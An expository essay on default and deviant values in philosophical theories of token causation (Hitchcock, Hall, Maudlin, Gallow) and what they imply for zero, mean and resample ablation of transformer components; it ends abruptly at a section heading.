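# Default and deviant values in causal models, and whether neural network components have them

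## Causal models, network components and what it means to switch something off

In the philosophy of causation, a default value is the value that a feature of the world has when nothing acts on it, or when the system it belongs to runs normally. Any other value is deviant. For example, a person's default state might be standing still, in which case throwing a rock is deviant. Between 2004 and 2007, Peter Menzies, Ned Hall and Christopher Hitchcock each argued that an account of what caused what needs this distinction, and that causes are, in the central cases, departures from a default. Hitchcock explains defaults by states that persist without a cause, Hall by default states and the removal of events, and Menzies by the normal working of a system.

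Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. To find out what one part of a network contributes, they replace its output with another value and see what changes. People often call this switching the part off, but the part has no off switch, so the researchers have to choose the value. None of the three philosophers was writing about such networks, so we have to work out what their definitions, which were made for other things, imply about a network component. Both fields do, however, use causal models.

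### Three variables and a broken window

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a small example. Billy and Suzy are both holding rocks near a window. Suzy throws, Billy does not, and the window breaks. Let S be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, let B do the same for Billy, and let W be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it stays whole. The model is then:

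S = 1
B = 0
W = max(B, S)

The last line means that one throw is enough to break the window. The values of S and B come from outside the model, and the value of W comes from S and B. The right-hand side of the equation fixes the left, never the reverse. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equation to an assignment statement in a programming language.

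An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If we replace the first line with S = 0, the third line gives W = max(0, 0) = 0, so the window doesn't break. If we instead replace the third line with W = 0, which represents fitting unbreakable glass, S is still 1, because the effects of an intervention travel only downstream.

In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) defines Y as counterfactually dependent on X if replacing X's equation with some other value of X would change the value of Y. So the breaking of the window depends on Suzy's throw but not on Billy's restraint, since the window would still have broken if he had thrown a rock too.

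Token causation is the relation between particular events, as in "this throw broke that window", as opposed to the general truth that rocks break windows. One event can cause another even when the second does not counterfactually depend on the first, so the simplest theory of token causation, which equates it with counterfactual dependence, is wrong. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, while Billy holds back and would have thrown only if she had not. Let S and B be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, respectively, and W be 1 if the window breaks, so that B = 1 − S. Setting S to 0 makes B equal 1, so W is still 1. The breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone calls her throw the cause. Philosophers call this preemption and have proposed several ways to repair the theory. One is to test whether W depends on S while holding B at its actual value of 0.

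Defaults entered the subject because of a harder problem for these repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and jumps clear. Few people want to say that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive. Yet with a suitable choice of variables, a case of this kind has the same equations and values as a case of preemption, where people do see a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that any definition of token causation must use more than the equations. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* offers one version of this addition, treating the sorting of values into default and deviant as a separate component of a causal model, alongside the equations.

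### What would have been there instead

"If Suzy had not thrown" is easy to interpret because S has only two values, and one of them is plainly the absence of a throw. The same is true of a light switch. Variables with more values are harder. The encyclopedia's entry on causal models also describes a gas grill whose flame can be off, low, medium or high, which leaves the meat raw, rare, medium or well done, respectively. Suppose the flame was low and the meat came out rare. If the flame had not been low, the meat might have been raw or well done. In the entry's logic, "not low" means "off or medium or high", and a conditional is true only if it holds for all three. So we can conclude little more than that the meat would not have been rare.

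A flame can be off, but a room always has some temperature, and no number on the scale represents the absence of one. Zero Celsius is the freezing point of water, and absolute zero is not the temperature the room would have had if nobody had touched the heating.

Even a variable with only two values may have no off value. *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a lamp with two bulbs and a selector that sends power to the left one or the right one. Filipa moves the selector to the right, Phoebe turns on the power, and the right bulb lights the room. The selector's only alternative to "right" is "left", and neither position is off. Phoebe's power supply does have an off position. It seems natural to call her action a cause of the light in the room, but not Filipa's, since the room would have been lit with the selector in either position.

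One way to remove the ambiguity is to make speakers name the alternative. Hitchcock took this approach in the 1990s, and the encyclopedia illustrates it with Paul, who smokes a pack of cigarettes a day and develops lung cancer. His habit seems to be a cause of the disease when compared with never smoking, but not when compared with smoking two packs a day. A default is an alternative that comes with the variable, so speakers don't have to name one each time. In his 2007 paper, Hitchcock admits that variables with many values raise the question of how much change, and what kind, is enough for causation, and he offers no comprehensive answer. This hardly matters for his examples of poisoners and bodyguards, but almost every variable in a neural network has many values.

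### A transformer as a causal model

The transformer is the type of neural network used in current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that could come next.

The network first uses a learned table to convert each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) called its embedding, which usually includes some information about the token's position. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps for each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each component in a layer reads the stream, computes a vector, and adds it to the stream. This added vector is the component's write.

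Two kinds of component do most of the work. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it assigns weights, which sum to one, to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from them, and turns the average into a write. The other kind is the neuron in a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

a = f(u · n + c)
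write = a × w

Here n is the stream as the neuron reads it, u is the neuron's list of input weights, c is a fixed number, its bias, and f is a simple curve, the activation function. The result a is the neuron's activation, a single number, and it scales a fixed output vector w. Many models also add a bias vector to the stream after each block of components, whatever the input. Leaving aside variations between models, a layer therefore amounts to

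new stream = old stream + head writes + neuron writes + biases

with the neurons reading the stream after the heads have written to it.

Before a component reads the stream, a normalization step rescales it to a standard size. Changing one write therefore also slightly changes the scale at which later components read every other write. After the last layer, the network normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get an output score for each token. A higher score makes a token more probable.

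A transformer described this way is a causal model in the full technical sense. The input tokens are the variables whose values come from outside. Stream vectors, head outputs, activations and scores are the other variables, and the trained weights and biases are constants in their equations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such models, intended to cover neural networks. Its interventions include the familiar one of replacing the mechanism for a variable with a constant. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) notes that a network is unusual in being a closed system in which the investigator can observe and alter every quantity. Unlike the model of the window, which leaves out the wind, the thickness of the glass and much else, a transformer's equations include everything that affects its output, because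 the computer produces the output by evaluating them.

A causal model, as Geiger and colleagues define it, consists of variables, the range of values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable. Nothing in the definition marks one value in the range as the default, or "off", value.

### Neurons that fire and neurons that output a number

The word "neuron" can cause confusion here, because philosophers of causation have long drawn their examples as neuron diagrams. Each circle in a diagram is an imaginary unit that is either firing or not firing, as shown by its shading. An arrow from one circle to another means that the first, if it fires, makes the second fire, while a line with a round head means that it stops the second from firing. A diagram neuron with no active arrow coming in doesn't fire. The off state is thus part of the drawing convention, and Hitchcock observes that this convention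 already assumes something like his principle that deviant values come from other deviant values.

Artificial neurons have no such convention. A neuron's activation is a real number, which may be positive, negative or zero depending on the activation function. People say that an artificial neuron "fires" when its activation is large, but they choose the threshold. An attention head outputs a vector, so even "large" is imprecise. Philosophers' intuitions about silence and firing come from diagrams whose units are silent by construction, so they do not automatically apply to network components. Hitchcock also doubts that these diagrams are a good general tool for representing causal structure, and prefers equations.

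### Three ways to take a component out

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a chosen value to see what the component contributes. Three choices are common. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over some dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the same component's activation on a different input.

The third has the same form as the "interchange intervention" of Geiger and colleagues, who explain it with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that some location inside the network holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The intervention then overwrites that location with the value it has when the input is 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

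In the same toy network, the effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. If the location holds a plain number and the inputs are 4, 5 and 6, the location holds 9 and the output is 15. Zero ablation changes the output to 0 + 6 = 6, and resampling from the input 1, 2, 3 changes it to 3 + 6 = 9. Mean ablation leaves the output at 9 + 6 = 15, even though the location supplies more than half of that total, because the average sum of two digits is also 9 when all digits from 0 to 9 are equally common.

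That is partly an accident of the input, and other digits would expose the location. For some components no input would. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 5 on every text the network ever reads, and which adds 5 to a score that stands at 7. Ignoring normalization, the line of arithmetic is

zero: 7 − 5 + 0 = 2; mean or resample: 7 − 5 + 5 = 7

The neuron matters a good deal by the first test and never matters by the other two. All three results correctly describe what the equations yield under an intervention. They differ only because each test uses a different standard for what counts as the neuron doing nothing. The neuron is always in a deviant state if its default is zero, and never in one if its default is its usual value.

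Hitchcock notes that the equations alone are enough to predict what a system will do, including under an intervention, and that token causation enters when people look back and ask which event was responsible for an outcome. An investigator who wants only a complete list of how the score changes under every possible replacement therefore does not need to choose a default. But "what did this head contribute to this answer?" is a backward-looking question, and the list does not answer it.

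Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective, but that once the modeler has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. Defaults need further justification, which is delicate because "normal" can refer to a moral obligation, a social convention, a prototype or a statistical frequency. In a transformer, the equations are beyond dispute because the code and weights specify them. It is much less clear whether the network determines which value counts as off or the investigator chooses it.

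## Hitchcock on states that persist without a cause

For Hitchcock, the default value of a variable is the one we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes. He makes this more specific with the idea of a self-sustaining state, which persists without anything else having to maintain it. A door that was closed a minute ago will still be closed now unless someone has opened it, so "closed" is its default.

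The more specific version matters because expectation alone could pick out a different value. Suppose a church bell rings at noon every day. Everyone expects it to ring at noon tomorrow, but the ringing stops when nobody pulls the rope. If defaults are self-sustaining states, the bell's default is silence, however regularly it rings.

We need a theory to know which states sustain themselves, and Hitchcock accepts both scientific and folk theories. In Newtonian physics, for example, an object's velocity sustains itself, but its acceleration does not. He includes folk theories because he wants to explain everyday judgments about causes. He considers admitting only genuine laws of nature, but doubts that a theory of causation could then match those judgments.

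As a result, the default can change with the level of analysis. In folk biology, people stay alive unless something kills them, so "alive" is the default. A physiologist, who knows how much work the body's delicate systems must do to keep a person alive, might treat death as the default. Whether a state is a default can also depend on the state before it, so inspecting the state alone is not always enough to tell. Death is deviant for someone who started the day healthy. But in the story where Jesus raises Lazarus from the dead, the default is that Lazarus is still dead at the end, because he was dead at the start.

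Hitchcock adds some rules of thumb for telling deviant values from defaults. Temporary actions and events tend to be deviant. Voluntary movement is deviant, and anything a person can do while keeping still is a default. Deviant outcomes usually seem to need an explanation, while defaults often do not. Deviant values are often positive events and defaults are often absences, but he treats this as a tendency, not a definition.

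### From defaults to causes

Leibniz's Principle of Sufficient Reason is that nothing happens without a sufficient reason why it should be so rather than otherwise. Hitchcock borrows the name and restricts the principle to deviant values. Call the variables on the right-hand side of a variable's equation its parents. His version is then:

If a variable has parents, and all of them take default values, the variable takes a default value too.

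In other words, a deviant value has to come from at least one deviant parent. A variable without parents satisfies the principle trivially.

Hitchcock does not require every causal model to obey this principle, because every model leaves something out. When a variable takes a deviant value even though all its parents have default values, he infers that some variable outside the model explains it. If a model contains only a light switch and a lamp, and the lamp lights up while the switch is off, there must be another source of power.

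He then applies the idea to the causal network connecting X to Y, which contains X, Y and every variable on a path of equations from X to Y. This network is self-contained if each variable with parents in the network takes a default value whenever all those parents do, while any parents outside the network keep their actual values.

His central proposal, which he labels TC, is about these networks:

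If the causal network connecting X to Y is self-contained, then the value of X is a token cause of the value of Y if and only if Y counterfactually depends on X.

The simplest theory of token causation is right about self-contained networks. Hitchcock argues that in these networks the pattern of dependence reflects the connection between the two events themselves. In other networks, an outside factor may have created or hidden the dependence.

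### Omission and Early Preemption

In Hitchcock's example Omission, Assassin poisons Victim's coffee. Bodyguard has an antidote but withholds it, and Victim dies. Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if Bodyguard gives the antidote, and D be 1 if Victim dies. The default value of each variable is 0.

A = 1
B = 0
D = A and not-B

Victim's death depends on both Assassin and Bodyguard, since D would have been 0 if A had been 0 or if B had been 1. Yet most of us feel a difference between the two. "Assassin poisoned the coffee and Victim died" is a complete story, while "Bodyguard withheld an antidote and Victim died" makes us ask what the antidote was for.

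The definition of a self-contained network captures this difference. The network connecting A to D contains only those two variables. A has no parents, so it meets the definition's condition. D's only parent in the network is A. If we set A to 0 and keep B at its actual value of 0, D is 0, which is a default value. The network is therefore self-contained, and since D depends on A, the poisoning is a token cause of the death according to TC.

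The network connecting B to D contains only B and D. B passes the test for self-containment because it has no parents. To check D, we set B to its default of 0 and keep A at its actual value of 1. D is then 1, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained and TC does not apply. The death depends on Bodyguard's inaction only because of the poison, which lies outside the network. Hitchcock calls this parasitic dependence.

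Early Preemption has the same structure as the story of Suzy and Billy's rocks, but with poison. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim dies. If Assassin had not poisoned it, Backup would have. B now stands for Backup poisoning the coffee.

A = 1
B = not-A
D = A or B

The network connecting A to D contains all three variables, because A affects D both directly and through B. A passes because it has no parents, and D passes because it is 0 when A and B are both 0. But B fails, because its only parent is A, and B is 1 when A is 0. The network is therefore not self-contained, so TC does not apply, and the poisoning can still be a cause even though D does not depend on A.

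Nor does TC explain why it is one. For that, Hitchcock suggests borrowing a test such as the one he proposed in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001), which generalizes the earlier test in which Billy was kept from throwing. We hold every variable off a chosen path from cause to effect at its actual value, then check whether the effect depends on the cause. With B held at 0, D equals A, so the death depends on the poisoning and the path is "active".

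Hitchcock's conclusion distinguishes four possibilities:

| | Self-contained network | Network that is not self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect depends on the candidate** | Strong inclination to call it a cause: the poisoning in Omission | Parasitic dependence, about which people disagree: the withheld antidote in Omission |
| **Effect does not depend on the candidate** | Strong inclination to deny that it is a cause: the staged rescue below | Another theory has to decide: the poisoning in Early Preemption |

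### Same equations, different defaults

Hitchcock uses the staged rescue case against his own 2001 test. An assistant bodyguard who wants a promotion puts a harmless antidote in Victim's coffee. His buddy waits until the antidote is there and then adds poison, so that the assistant will appear to have foiled an assassination. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let A be 1 if the assistant adds the antidote, B be 1 if the buddy adds the poison, and D be 1 if Victim dies.

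A = 1
B = A
D = B and not-A

The equations have the same structure as those for Early Preemption, although the two cases look different. If we write b for not-B and d for not-D, the equations become b = not-A and d = A or b, with the same actual values as before (A = 1, b = 0, d = 1). The active path test uses only the equations and these values, so it gives the same result in both cases and counts the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival. Many people reject that result, some accept it, and many have no clear opinion.

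The cases differ in which values are defaults. When the assistant does nothing, the buddy does nothing either, so B takes its default value when A does. D is 0 when A and B are both 0, so this network is self-contained. Without the antidote there would have been no poison to neutralize, so Victim's survival does not depend on the antidote, and TC implies that the antidote did not cause the survival.

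Hitchcock separates another pair of cases in the same way. In one, two assassins each add a lethal dose to the coffee, and most people call both acts causes of the death. In the other, which he takes from Eric Hiddleston, an assassin has a change of heart and adds no poison, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Nobody wants to say the antidote saved Victim. In both cases the outcome would have been the same without the act in question, and relabeling the values again turns one set of equations into the other.

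Without the antidote, Victim would still have been alive, which is the default. The network connecting the antidote to survival is therefore self-contained, and TC excludes the antidote as a cause. Without the first assassin's dose, Victim would still have died from the second, which is deviant. The network connecting the first dose to death is therefore not self-contained, so TC allows another theory to count that dose as a cause.

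### Defaults can still be causes

Hitchcock leaves open whether parasitic dependence is genuine causation, because philosophers disagree about it. He does not claim that only departures from a default are causes. Someone who thinks that Bodyguard helped to cause Victim's death by withholding the antidote can accept everything in the paper.

Dependence can also be parasitic when the candidate cause takes a deviant value. If we change Omission so that Bodyguard gives the antidote and Victim lives, B is 1, a deviant value. Victim's survival depends on Bodyguard's act, but the network connecting them is not self-contained, because Victim dies when B is 0. The dependence is therefore parasitic, as it is when Bodyguard withholds the antidote and Victim dies.

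Taken literally, TC even implies that some default values are token causes. Suppose Assassin does nothing, Bodyguard does nothing and Victim lives, so that A, B and D are all 0. The network connecting A to D is self-contained, and D would have been 1 if A had been 1. By TC, then, Assassin's doing nothing is a token cause of Victim's survival.

TC does exclude a deviant effect of a default cause within a self-contained network. If X has a default value, so do the variables that depend only on X within the network, then the variables that depend on those, and so on up to Y. So if X has a default value and Y has a deviant one, the network cannot be self-contained, and any dependence of Y on X is parasitic.

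Hitchcock uses this to explain why we call a dropped cigarette the cause of a forest fire and the oxygen in the air a background condition. Hart and Honoré defended this distinction in legal theory, but Mill and Lewis thought it arbitrary. In Hitchcock's example, Victim would not have died if his digestive system had not carried the poison into his blood. Digestion is a process rather than an absence, but it is a default because it continues by itself unless something interferes. The equations are the same as in Omission, with working digestion in place of the withheld antidote, and the death depends on digestion parasitically.

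### More than two values

Hitchcock allows a variable to have several default values or several deviant ones, so he formally represents the default as a set of values. In his example, Assassin uses a poison that would cause a painful death, and Bodyguard adds a weak antidote that cannot save Victim but makes the death painless. The variable D is now 0 if Victim survives, 1 if he dies painfully and 2 if he dies painlessly. Only 0 is a default, so D has two deviant values.

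A = 1
B = 1
D = A × (B + 1)

D is therefore 2, and it depends on both A and B. Without the poison (A = 0), D would have been 0, so the network connecting A to D is self-contained and the poisoning is a token cause of the painless death. Without the antidote (B = 0), D would have been 1, which is deviant, so the dependence of D on the antidote is parasitic. This fits the way we talk, since we would say that Bodyguard affected how Victim died but did not cause him to die. We could also say that the antidote caused a painless death rather than a painful one. Hitchcock thinks this is correct, but that it does not explain why Assassin seems to be more of a cause than Bodyguard.

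The example works neatly because both of Victim's possible deaths fall on the same side of the line between default and deviant. In a less neat case, a man swallows so much poison that he vomits it up and survives, although half the amount would have killed him. Let the dose be 0, 1 or 2, with 0 as the default. He survives if the dose is 0 or 2 and dies if it is 1. The network connecting the dose to his death is self-contained, since he lives if he takes nothing. His survival also depends on the dose under Hitchcock's definition, which requires only that some other value would have changed the outcome. So TC implies that swallowing a huge amount of poison caused him to survive, which is reasonable compared with swallowing half the amount but absurd compared with swallowing none.

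Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, identifies conditions that rule out such results. His theory of causation implies a principle close to TC if the network is self-contained, every variable has exactly one default value, and we compare the cause with a specific alternative, where either the cause or the alternative is the default. All the self-contained networks in Hitchcock's paper meet these conditions. A comparison between a huge dose of poison and half that dose does not, because neither dose is the default.

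When a variable has many values, Gallow prefers to rank them from most to least default. For example, a chef might stand about, cook a normal meal or cook a poisoned one. If we suppose he did not cook the poisoned meal, we naturally imagine that he cooked a normal one. If we suppose he did not cook a normal meal, we imagine him standing about. So standing about is the most default value, and cooking a poisoned meal is the least.

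This ordering lets him replace self-contained networks with what he calls self-sustained ones. In a self-sustained network, moving some of a variable's parents in the network towards their defaults either leaves the variable unchanged or moves it towards its own default. On Gallow's theory, causation and counterfactual dependence always coincide in such a network. The network for the man who swallowed the poison is not self-sustained, because halving his dose moves it closer to its default but kills him.

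### Inertial variables

Some variables have a default that changes. Hitchcock's example is the velocity of an object at a certain time. In Aristotelian physics, an object comes to rest unless something keeps it moving, so its default velocity is zero. In Newtonian physics no particular velocity is the default. The object keeps the velocity it has until a net force acts on it, so its default velocity at a later time is its velocity at the earlier time:

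default of V(later) = V(earlier)

Hitchcock calls such a variable inertial. The state of being alive or dead is similar, which is why Lazarus's default is to stay dead.

Inertial variables help with late preemption, where the effect cuts off the backup cause. Assassin and Badgirl both poison Victim's coffee, which he drinks at noon. Assassin's poison kills within an hour, while Badgirl's takes between one and two hours. Victim is dead at one o'clock. Assassin killed him and Badgirl did not, although her poison alone would have killed him by two. Let A be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, and B be 1 if Badgirl does. Let D1 be 1 if Victim is dead at one, and D2 be 1 if he is dead at two.

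A = 1
B = 1
D1 = A
D2 = B or D1

The defaults of A, B and D1 are 0, but the default of D2 is whatever value D1 has. Since D1 is 1, D2's default is also 1, meaning that Victim is still dead at two. The network connecting B to D2 is self-contained, because D2 still takes its default value when B is 0. D2 does not depend on B, so TC implies that Badgirl's poison did not cause Victim to be dead at two, which fits Hitchcock's point that someone who is already dead can't be killed.

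If the default of D2 were always 0, this argument would fail. Setting B to 0 would leave D2 at the deviant value 1, so the network would not be self-contained and TC could not rule out Badgirl.

For Assassin, the relevant network contains A, D1 and D2. If D1 is 0, Badgirl's poison still makes D2 equal 1, which is now deviant because Victim was alive an hour earlier. This network is therefore not self-contained, so TC does not settle whether Assassin caused Victim to be dead at two. Hitchcock again relies on another theory, which gives the expected answer because D2 would depend on A if Badgirl had done nothing. TC does apply to the earlier time, and it implies that Assassin's act, not Badgirl's, caused Victim to be dead at one.

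### Where the account runs out

The need for another theory causes trouble when a variable has no off value. The selector on the two-bulb lamp is an example, and its position does not seem to be a cause of the light in the room. Gallow uses a version with a single light, which current reaches through either a left or a right wire. The power is on and the switch is set to the left. A switch stays in whichever position it is set to, so neither position is more of a default than the other.

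Suppose we count both switch positions as defaults and current in a wire as deviant. Then the left wire carries a deviant current although its only parent in the network, the switch, has a default value. The network is therefore not self-contained, and the light does not depend on the switch, so TC does not apply. For the active path test, we hold the right wire at its actual state, without current, and imagine the switch set to the right. Neither wire carries current and the light is off, so the switch's setting counts as a cause. Gallow lists the 2001 account among the theories with this unwelcome result. Hitchcock's later paper avoids this result only by leaving the case undecided.

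TC can also give a doubtful answer where it does apply. An anonymous referee gave Hitchcock a case in which the coffee contains poison and two bodyguards each add enough antidote to neutralize it. If either had done nothing, Victim would still have survived, and survival is the default. So the network connecting each bodyguard to Victim's survival is self-contained, his survival depends on neither, and TC implies that neither caused it. Hitchcock admits that this may seem wrong. He replies that the bodyguard who acted first did the neutralizing, and that TC gives this answer once we add variables for the state of the coffee after each antidote. But then the verdict depends on how much detail we put in the model, and Hitchcock calls choosing an appropriate model "more a matter of art than science."

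Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer draw a more radical conclusion from the importance of the model. They think we can do without defaults, because the puzzling cases arise from bad choices of variables. Gallow replies that we can imagine simple systems of neurons with exactly the equations in question and no simplifying assumptions, so we cannot blame the model for leaving something out. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, finds that Blanchard and Schaffer's objection has more force against one argument for defaults. According to that argument, people who seem to share a causal model but disagree about what caused what must have different defaults in mind. The argument seems vulnerable as a description of how people reason, because they may not share a model.

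*Following the FAD*, a paper on how well theories of causation match what people say about particular cases, concludes that theories like Hitchcock's, which use defaults, have done better than those that use only the structure of the model. This is some evidence that defaults are part of how people judge causation, but it does not show that a system has a default independently of the people who judge it.

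Hitchcock would not be troubled by that. He calls his approach pragmatic and suspects that no single coherent concept lies behind our judgments of token causation. He thinks several considerations influence these judgments, and that TC describes a strong one. He therefore claims only that we are strongly inclined to judge as TC implies, and he expects people to be divided when TC conflicts with the active path test. He thinks causation as a whole remains objective because the equations are objective. For example, whether an antidote would have saved Victim does not depend on which values anyone treats as defaults.

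## Hall on default states and the removal of events

Hitchcock's principle about self-contained networks does not cover preemption, which needs another theory. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, includes defaults in the definition of a cause, so that a single definition covers preemption too. Hall simplifies a situation by removing some of its events, then checks whether the effect depends on the suspected cause in what is left. Removing an event requires knowing what would be there instead, so Hall also needs a general account of default states, which is hard to give.

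### Two diagrams with the same equations

Hall wants defaults because two situations can have the same equations and values and still differ in what causes what. His preemption case is a neuron diagram. Neurons A and C both fire. C triggers D, which triggers E. A would have triggered B, and B would have triggered E, but C blocks B. With 1 for firing and 0 for silence, the model is:

A = 1
C = 1
B = A and not-C
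D = C
E = B or D

C's firing, but not A's, is a cause of E's firing. In another diagram, which Hall calls a short circuit, C fires and triggers both B and D. B would make E fire, but D prevents it. A could also have triggered B, but A is silent. C both creates and removes a threat to E's silence, like the boulder that makes the hiker jump clear, and few people would call C a cause of the silence. Yet *Causation, Production, and Dependence* shows that the two models match exactly. If a, b and e stand for the silence of A, B and E, the equations for the short circuit are b = a and not-C, D = C, and e = b or D, and every variable has the same value as its counterpart above.

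### Reductions

Hall calls a variant of a situation a reduction if every variable in the variant has either its actual value or its default value. To look for a reduction, we set some of the variables whose values come from outside the model to their defaults, and work out the other variables from the equations. If any variable then has a deviant value that it doesn't have in the actual situation, the variant is not a reduction.

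An event C is then a cause of an event E if E depends on C either in the actual situation or in some reduction where C and E both still occur.

The preemption diagram has only two variables with values from outside, so we can list every variant:

| | A | C | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What actually happens** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **A silent** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C silent** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
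| **Both silent** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the actual situation E does not depend on C, because E would still have fired if C had been silent. If we silence A, nothing else changes, so the result is a reduction in which C and E both still fire. If we also silence C, E does not fire. E therefore depends on C in this reduction, which makes C a cause.

To show that A is a cause, we would need a reduction in which E depends on A. E does depend on A in the variant where C is silent. But B fires in that variant and was silent in the actual situation, so the variant contains an event that never happened and isn't a reduction. The only other variant in which A fires is the actual situation, where E does not depend on A, so A is not a cause.

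In the short circuit, A is already silent. The only event we could remove from outside is C's firing, and E would still have been silent without it, so the definition doesn't count C as a cause of E's silence. The equations match those of the preemption case, but there we can remove A's firing, whose counterpart in the short circuit is a silence.

The same reasoning distinguishes Hitchcock's two assassins from the bodyguard who gives an antidote when there is no poison. If each assassin adds a lethal dose, we can remove one dose, and the death then depends on the other, so both doses are causes. If the assassin has a change of heart, there is no poison to remove, and Victim's survival doesn't depend on the antidote.

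Hall's definition also decides the case of the light with two wires, which Hitchcock's principle leaves open. If we move the switch from left to right, the right wire carries a current it did not carry before, so this variant is not a reduction. If we turn off the power, there is no light. The light does not depend on the switch in any reduction, so the switch's position is not a cause. The power is a cause, since the light depends on it in the actual situation.

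But these verdicts depend on what we include in the model. In Hitchcock's Early Preemption, Backup poisons the coffee if Assassin does not, and Assassin's act is the only variable whose value is set from outside the model. The act is therefore the only event we can remove, and Victim still dies without it. Hall's definition then implies that Assassin did not cause the death in this model.

We can repair the model by adding a variable for whether Backup is ready to act. If being ready is deviant, we can remove it, and the death then depends on Assassin. Neuron A has this role in Hall's diagram. But it isn't obvious that readiness is deviant. A man standing by with a vial in his pocket seems to be doing nothing, and if his readiness is a default, the variant without it is not a reduction.

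Hitchcock (2009) responds to Hall's critique of earlier accounts and presents counterexamples to Hall's new account. His reply, *Structural Equations and Causation*, has the same main title as Hall's paper.

In "Cause without Default", Blanchard and Schaffer argue for better models instead of defaults, and require a model to include enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation. McDonald shares their aim in "Essential Structure for Causal Models", but objects that they don't say which structure is essential. She proposes that a model must include any variable that partly mediates between a cause and its effect, and argues that the troublesome pairs of matching models then disappear. She also objects to defaults themselves, because different norms can conflict, and because causation would depend on our minds if a rule about who may borrow pens from a department office helped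 to decide what caused what. The objection about minds has less force against Hall, whose defaults are supposed to come from how a system behaves when left alone. Besides his reply about imaginary neurons, Gallow argues that we can easily imagine a story being as simple as its model, and that we take the alternatives in his examples seriously, unlike those in Blanchard and Schaffer's. His neurons seem the closest comparison for a transformer, since the equations are complete in both cases.

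### If nothing acted on it

Hall identifies a system's default state by asking what the system would do if nothing acted on it. A neuron in a neuron diagram would stay silent, so silence is its default state and firing is deviant.

Hall admits that this test is itself causal. Acting on a neuron means causing something to happen in it, so we need to understand causation before we can apply the test. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to define causation in other terms. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* holds that any theory of causation that relies on defaults is incomplete without an independent account of which values are defaults, although its own examples need only the assumption that neurons are silent by default.

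The circularity matters less to someone who already knows what affects what and only wants to find a system's default. But the test is still hard to apply inside a causal model. A variable with an equation always has parents, and the parents always have some value. "Nothing acts on it" must therefore mean that the parents have values that count as not acting on it, and we would need to know the parents' defaults to identify those values.

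Hall considers ways to state the test without mentioning causation, and rejects them. One is to ask what the system would do in an empty environment. This gives the right answer for a neuron, but not for a living person. A person in empty space soon dies, yet we treat staying alive as the default and look for a cause when someone dies. People need air, warmth and food to stay alive, so taking away their surroundings is itself a drastic interference.

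Another proposal is that a system's default is to stay unchanged. This works for the person and the neuron, but a moving particle keeps moving if left alone, so its position changes. A pendulum is also a counterexample, since its default is to swing. The pendulum is also a problem for the first proposal, because it needs gravity and something to hang from, and would not swing in an empty environment.

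### Newtonian particles

Maudlin, in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* (2004), had already used Newtonian particles to argue that we often find causes by looking for departures from a default. In his example, Newton's laws of motion hold, but forces act only between particles that come within an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a meter) of each other. Particle P is at rest, and a little later it is moving. In between, only particle Q comes close enough to exert a force on it. We can be certain that the collision with Q caused P to move.

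Maudlin then adds that the area around P may be full of machines that track Q's path, each ready to launch a replacement if Q swerves. We don't know how many there are or how they work, so we don't know whether P would have moved if Q had not hit it. Yet we are as certain as before that Q caused P to move, so our knowledge of the cause can't have come from knowing what would have happened without Q.

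Maudlin thinks it comes from the laws. Newton's first law describes how a body moves when no force acts on it, and the second describes how a force changes that motion. P was at rest, so it would have stayed at rest unless a force acted on it, and only Q could have supplied one.

If the first law were different, the same event might need no cause. Maudlin imagines particles that, when undisturbed, move for a while, stop for a while, and then set off again at the same speed. When such a particle sets off, it is only continuing in its natural state. So to tell whether an event is a departure from a default, we need to know the laws as well as the event.

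Maudlin calls laws quasi-Newtonian if one part describes how things behave when nothing acts on them and another describes what makes them deviate. He thinks we look for such laws wherever we can, because they let us find causes and make rough predictions from little information. For example, we expect a living body to stay alive, so coroners look for a cause of death. We expect a computer to carry on with whatever its program is doing until someone presses a key or moves the mouse. Both expectations are generalizations rather than laws of physics, and they hold fairly reliably once we have chosen a suitable way to describe the system.

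We can also avoid the circularity in Hall's test when we apply it to particles, because "nothing acts on it" can mean that the net force is zero, which we can calculate without first deciding what caused what. We have no such quantity for people or computers.

Maudlin says that philosophers also think of neurons in quasi-Newtonian terms, with silence as the undisturbed state, though he doesn't defend this as neurophysiology. On this view, if a neuron fires after receiving a single excitatory signal, that signal was the cause, whatever the rest of the neuron diagram looks like. He finds it puzzling that philosophers use these diagrams to test counterfactual theories of causation, since he thinks our confident judgments about the diagrams don't come from counterfactuals.

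### Why diagram neurons are easy

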